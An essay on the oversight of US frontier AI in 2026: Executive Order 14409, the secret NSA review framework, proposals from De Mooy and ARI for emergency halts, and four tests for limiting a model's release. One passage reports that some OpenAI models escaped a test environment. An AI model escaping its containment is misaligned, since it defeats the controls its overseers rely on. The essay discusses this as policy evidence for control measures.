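President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed officials to develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

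Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help officials choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early.

The 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to those partners, which may be well before the public gets it. In the earlier example, where the model went to selected companies in week 9 and to the public in week 20, the government could get access shortly before week 5. This access need not delay the release if the developer would have spent those weeks testing the model anyway. It becomes a limit only if the developer has to wait for the officials to finish.

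The order says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or approval before a model's release, and it gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Trump had called off signing an earlier version because he didn't want the government to slow innovation. Industry representatives had objected that a longer timeline would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

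Even so, the summer's events made people wonder how voluntary the process was, a question Hess (2026) raised in late July in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 through a two-week gated rollout, initially only to approved organisations, and the government had used export controls against Fable 5. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, thinks developers accepted the informal process mainly because they expected resisting it to leave them worse off. She adds that the GPT-5.6 rollout left basic matters undefined, such as when the review period starts, what justifies extending it and what happens when it ends.

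ARI, the advocacy group behind one of the plans for federal legislation, claims that the administration "is regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The Fable 5 order and the GPT-5.6 rollout give the claim some support, but two cases don't establish that this happens regularly, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after a short delay. The claim is hard to check because neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or say that one took place. OpenAI did say that it had submitted Astra for review, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive".

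### Can the government keep the rules secret?

The White House finished its AI framework by the deadline at the start of August. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

Semafor published a partial defence of this secrecy. It conceded that secret tests inspire little confidence and that nobody would accept them for medicines or cars. But it argued that the government has little to hide yet, because the science of testing models is about as advanced as aviation was in the 1920s. On this view, the review is useful mainly because it gives the government early notice of what is coming. That could help with both cyberattack and cyberdefence, which a government would want to keep private anyway.

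A government that wants a head start on repairs before a model is released has a good argument for early access, because it can use even an imperfect test to decide which systems to repair first. This is a poor argument for a power to stop releases, though. If the tests are too immature to certify a model as safe, they are also a weak basis for ruling that it is too dangerous to release.

De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable and that some technical details should stay classified. But she objects that developers can't find out what triggers a review, how long it may last or how to appeal. She points out that export-control rules for encryption have long included public thresholds, such as key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could similarly announce that they will review any model that can break into a well-defended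 network unaided, without publishing their tests for that ability.

She also wants every review to end in one of five ways. The developer could proceed, proceed with conditions, deploy the model to a limited group, wait for a fixed time while officials gather more evidence, or accept a restriction under a named law. Officials would have to give written reasons, and the developer could appeal to a different authority. If time ran out without a decision, the developer could release the model.

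Secrecy also affects competition. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government largely left developers of open-source models out of its preview of the framework, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published. A large company that has seen the rules can plan its next release around them, while a small one may learn of an objection only after it has trained its model. About 100 organisations had early access to covered models by August, and De Mooy notes that the government had not published how it chose them. A security firm left off the list could lose customers to one on it.

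Officials would need more expertise to stop a model's release than to examine the model. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the Commerce Department's testing centre, until recently called CAISI, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart received. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some thought this might bring the centre more money and attention, while others feared political interference with its findings. The NSA decides which models the order covers, so the centre's weakness matters most for the public, which has no other American government source of test results.

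### Powers that Congress has not yet created

By the end of November, the federal rules were still mostly voluntary. Tam, in *United States*, describes several bipartisan bills that would let the government suspend or shut down dangerous AI systems, but Congress had passed none of them. The administration preferred agreements with the companies. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed one of these as a step towards self-regulation but thought it left questions open. On 4 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, promised to publish within a week or two all the laws that apply to AI developers (Reuters, *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*). He warned that otherwise members of Congress might write rules that "could kill the industry".

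*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a business leaders' group has asked for the government to have the power to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. The new draft of Representative Trahan's FRONTIER Act would reportedly add milder measures, disclosure and audits, for AI systems that help to build their successors. The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of the next Congress.

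In June, Amodei argued that the executive order should go further and require tests for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). In November, he proposed letting the government block a model that independent testing had shown to be unsafe. He also suggested that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build an even more advanced one.

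The waiting period would apply to every sufficiently powerful model, whether or not anyone had found a fault in it. For a developer that produces a new model every six months, the wait would take up a third to a half of the time between models. Only a legislature should impose a limit this broad, because it is justified by a general judgment that AI research is moving too fast. Some critics think even this is too little, and Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

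ARI proposes a case-by-case emergency power. A senior official named in the law could order a developer to stop training a model, using it internally or releasing it, or to recall one already in use. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. To extend it, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The order would stay in force while the court considered the request, but only for a fixed period.

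De Mooy and ARI both protect developers from officials who never reach a decision, but they differ over ordinary disputes about safeguards. De Mooy would let a developer go ahead once the review period ended, whereas ARI says a developer should halt development or deployment while it is in dispute whether a safeguard is adequate. ARI's approach is safer if the dispute is about a step that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights. De Mooy's is usually better for a hosted model, which the developer can take offline again, because under ARI's rule an official could keep the model off the market just by continuing to disagree.

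### Four tests for a limit

Before imposing a limit, an authority should ask how severe the harm could be, how good the evidence is, whether the harm might come before an ordinary procedure could finish, and whether a milder duty would prevent most of the harm. OpenAI's criteria help it judge severity and urgency, since harm that is sudden or impossible to undo leaves little room to correct a mistake. ARI's standard for its emergency order is a sensible minimum for the evidence.

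A capability signal without supporting results is not enough evidence to justify a limit before release. If a start-up boasts that its unreleased model can shut down a city's water supply, officials have reason to ask for the test results, but not yet to halt the release.

OpenAI's August statement about Astra was better evidence than a boast, because it reported a possible danger that made the company's own work harder. The potential harm was severe, and it was fairly urgent because other OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment only weeks before. But a duty milder than a halt would have been enough, because OpenAI had already paused the work that fell short of its new controls. An authority needed only to see those controls and check that they worked. If OpenAI had refused to isolate the model, the test results and the refusal would have been reasonable grounds for a halt, whether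 or not OpenAI had made a statement.

Demonstrations vary more in how well they justify a limit. OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts were excellent evidence of an ability, but they fail on severity because that ability threatened nobody. Anthropic's demonstration of Claude Mythos Preview passes on severity, and largely on evidence because maintainers had confirmed and fixed software flaws. It was urgent for those maintainers, but they needed information and time, and Anthropic was already withholding the model from the public.

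Suppose instead that Anthropic had given the same demonstration and announced that it would publish the weights the next day. Almost none of the flaws had a fix yet, and nobody could have recalled the weights once they were published. A notice would have given maintainers one day to do months of work. An order to delay publication would then pass all four tests. The demonstration would supply much of the evidence for the order, but would not justify it if the developer were keeping its weights secure instead of publishing them.

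An explicit threat is different because it is evidence of what the speaker intends to do. In the earlier example, a developer wrote that it would lock a bank's payment system unless the bank signed a contract. A court could forbid the developer from accessing the bank's computers based on that letter alone. It hardly matters whether the developer was bluffing, because the order would take away nothing it had a right to.

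Halting all work on the model would need more justification, because the model's other users and the developer's staff have done nothing wrong. If the threat is grave enough, such as one to disable a country's power grid, a short halt could be justified before anyone has confirmed that the developer can carry it out. With the figures used at the start, a three-day halt costs $3 million instead of $30 million. If it would still prevent a third of $1 billion in damage, it is worthwhile when the chance of damage is above 0.9%. The chance is probably higher than that when a frontier developer makes such a threat in writing. In those three days, officials could find out whether the letter was genuine and whether the model could be used to carry out the threat. They would have to show a court their findings to extend the halt.

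Of the three, only an explicit threat of severe and unlawful harm could justify a limit by itself, and the limit should be short or confined to the threatened act. A threat to withdraw a service is usually a poor reason to halt a model, because a halt that covered the model customers use would also cut off the service.
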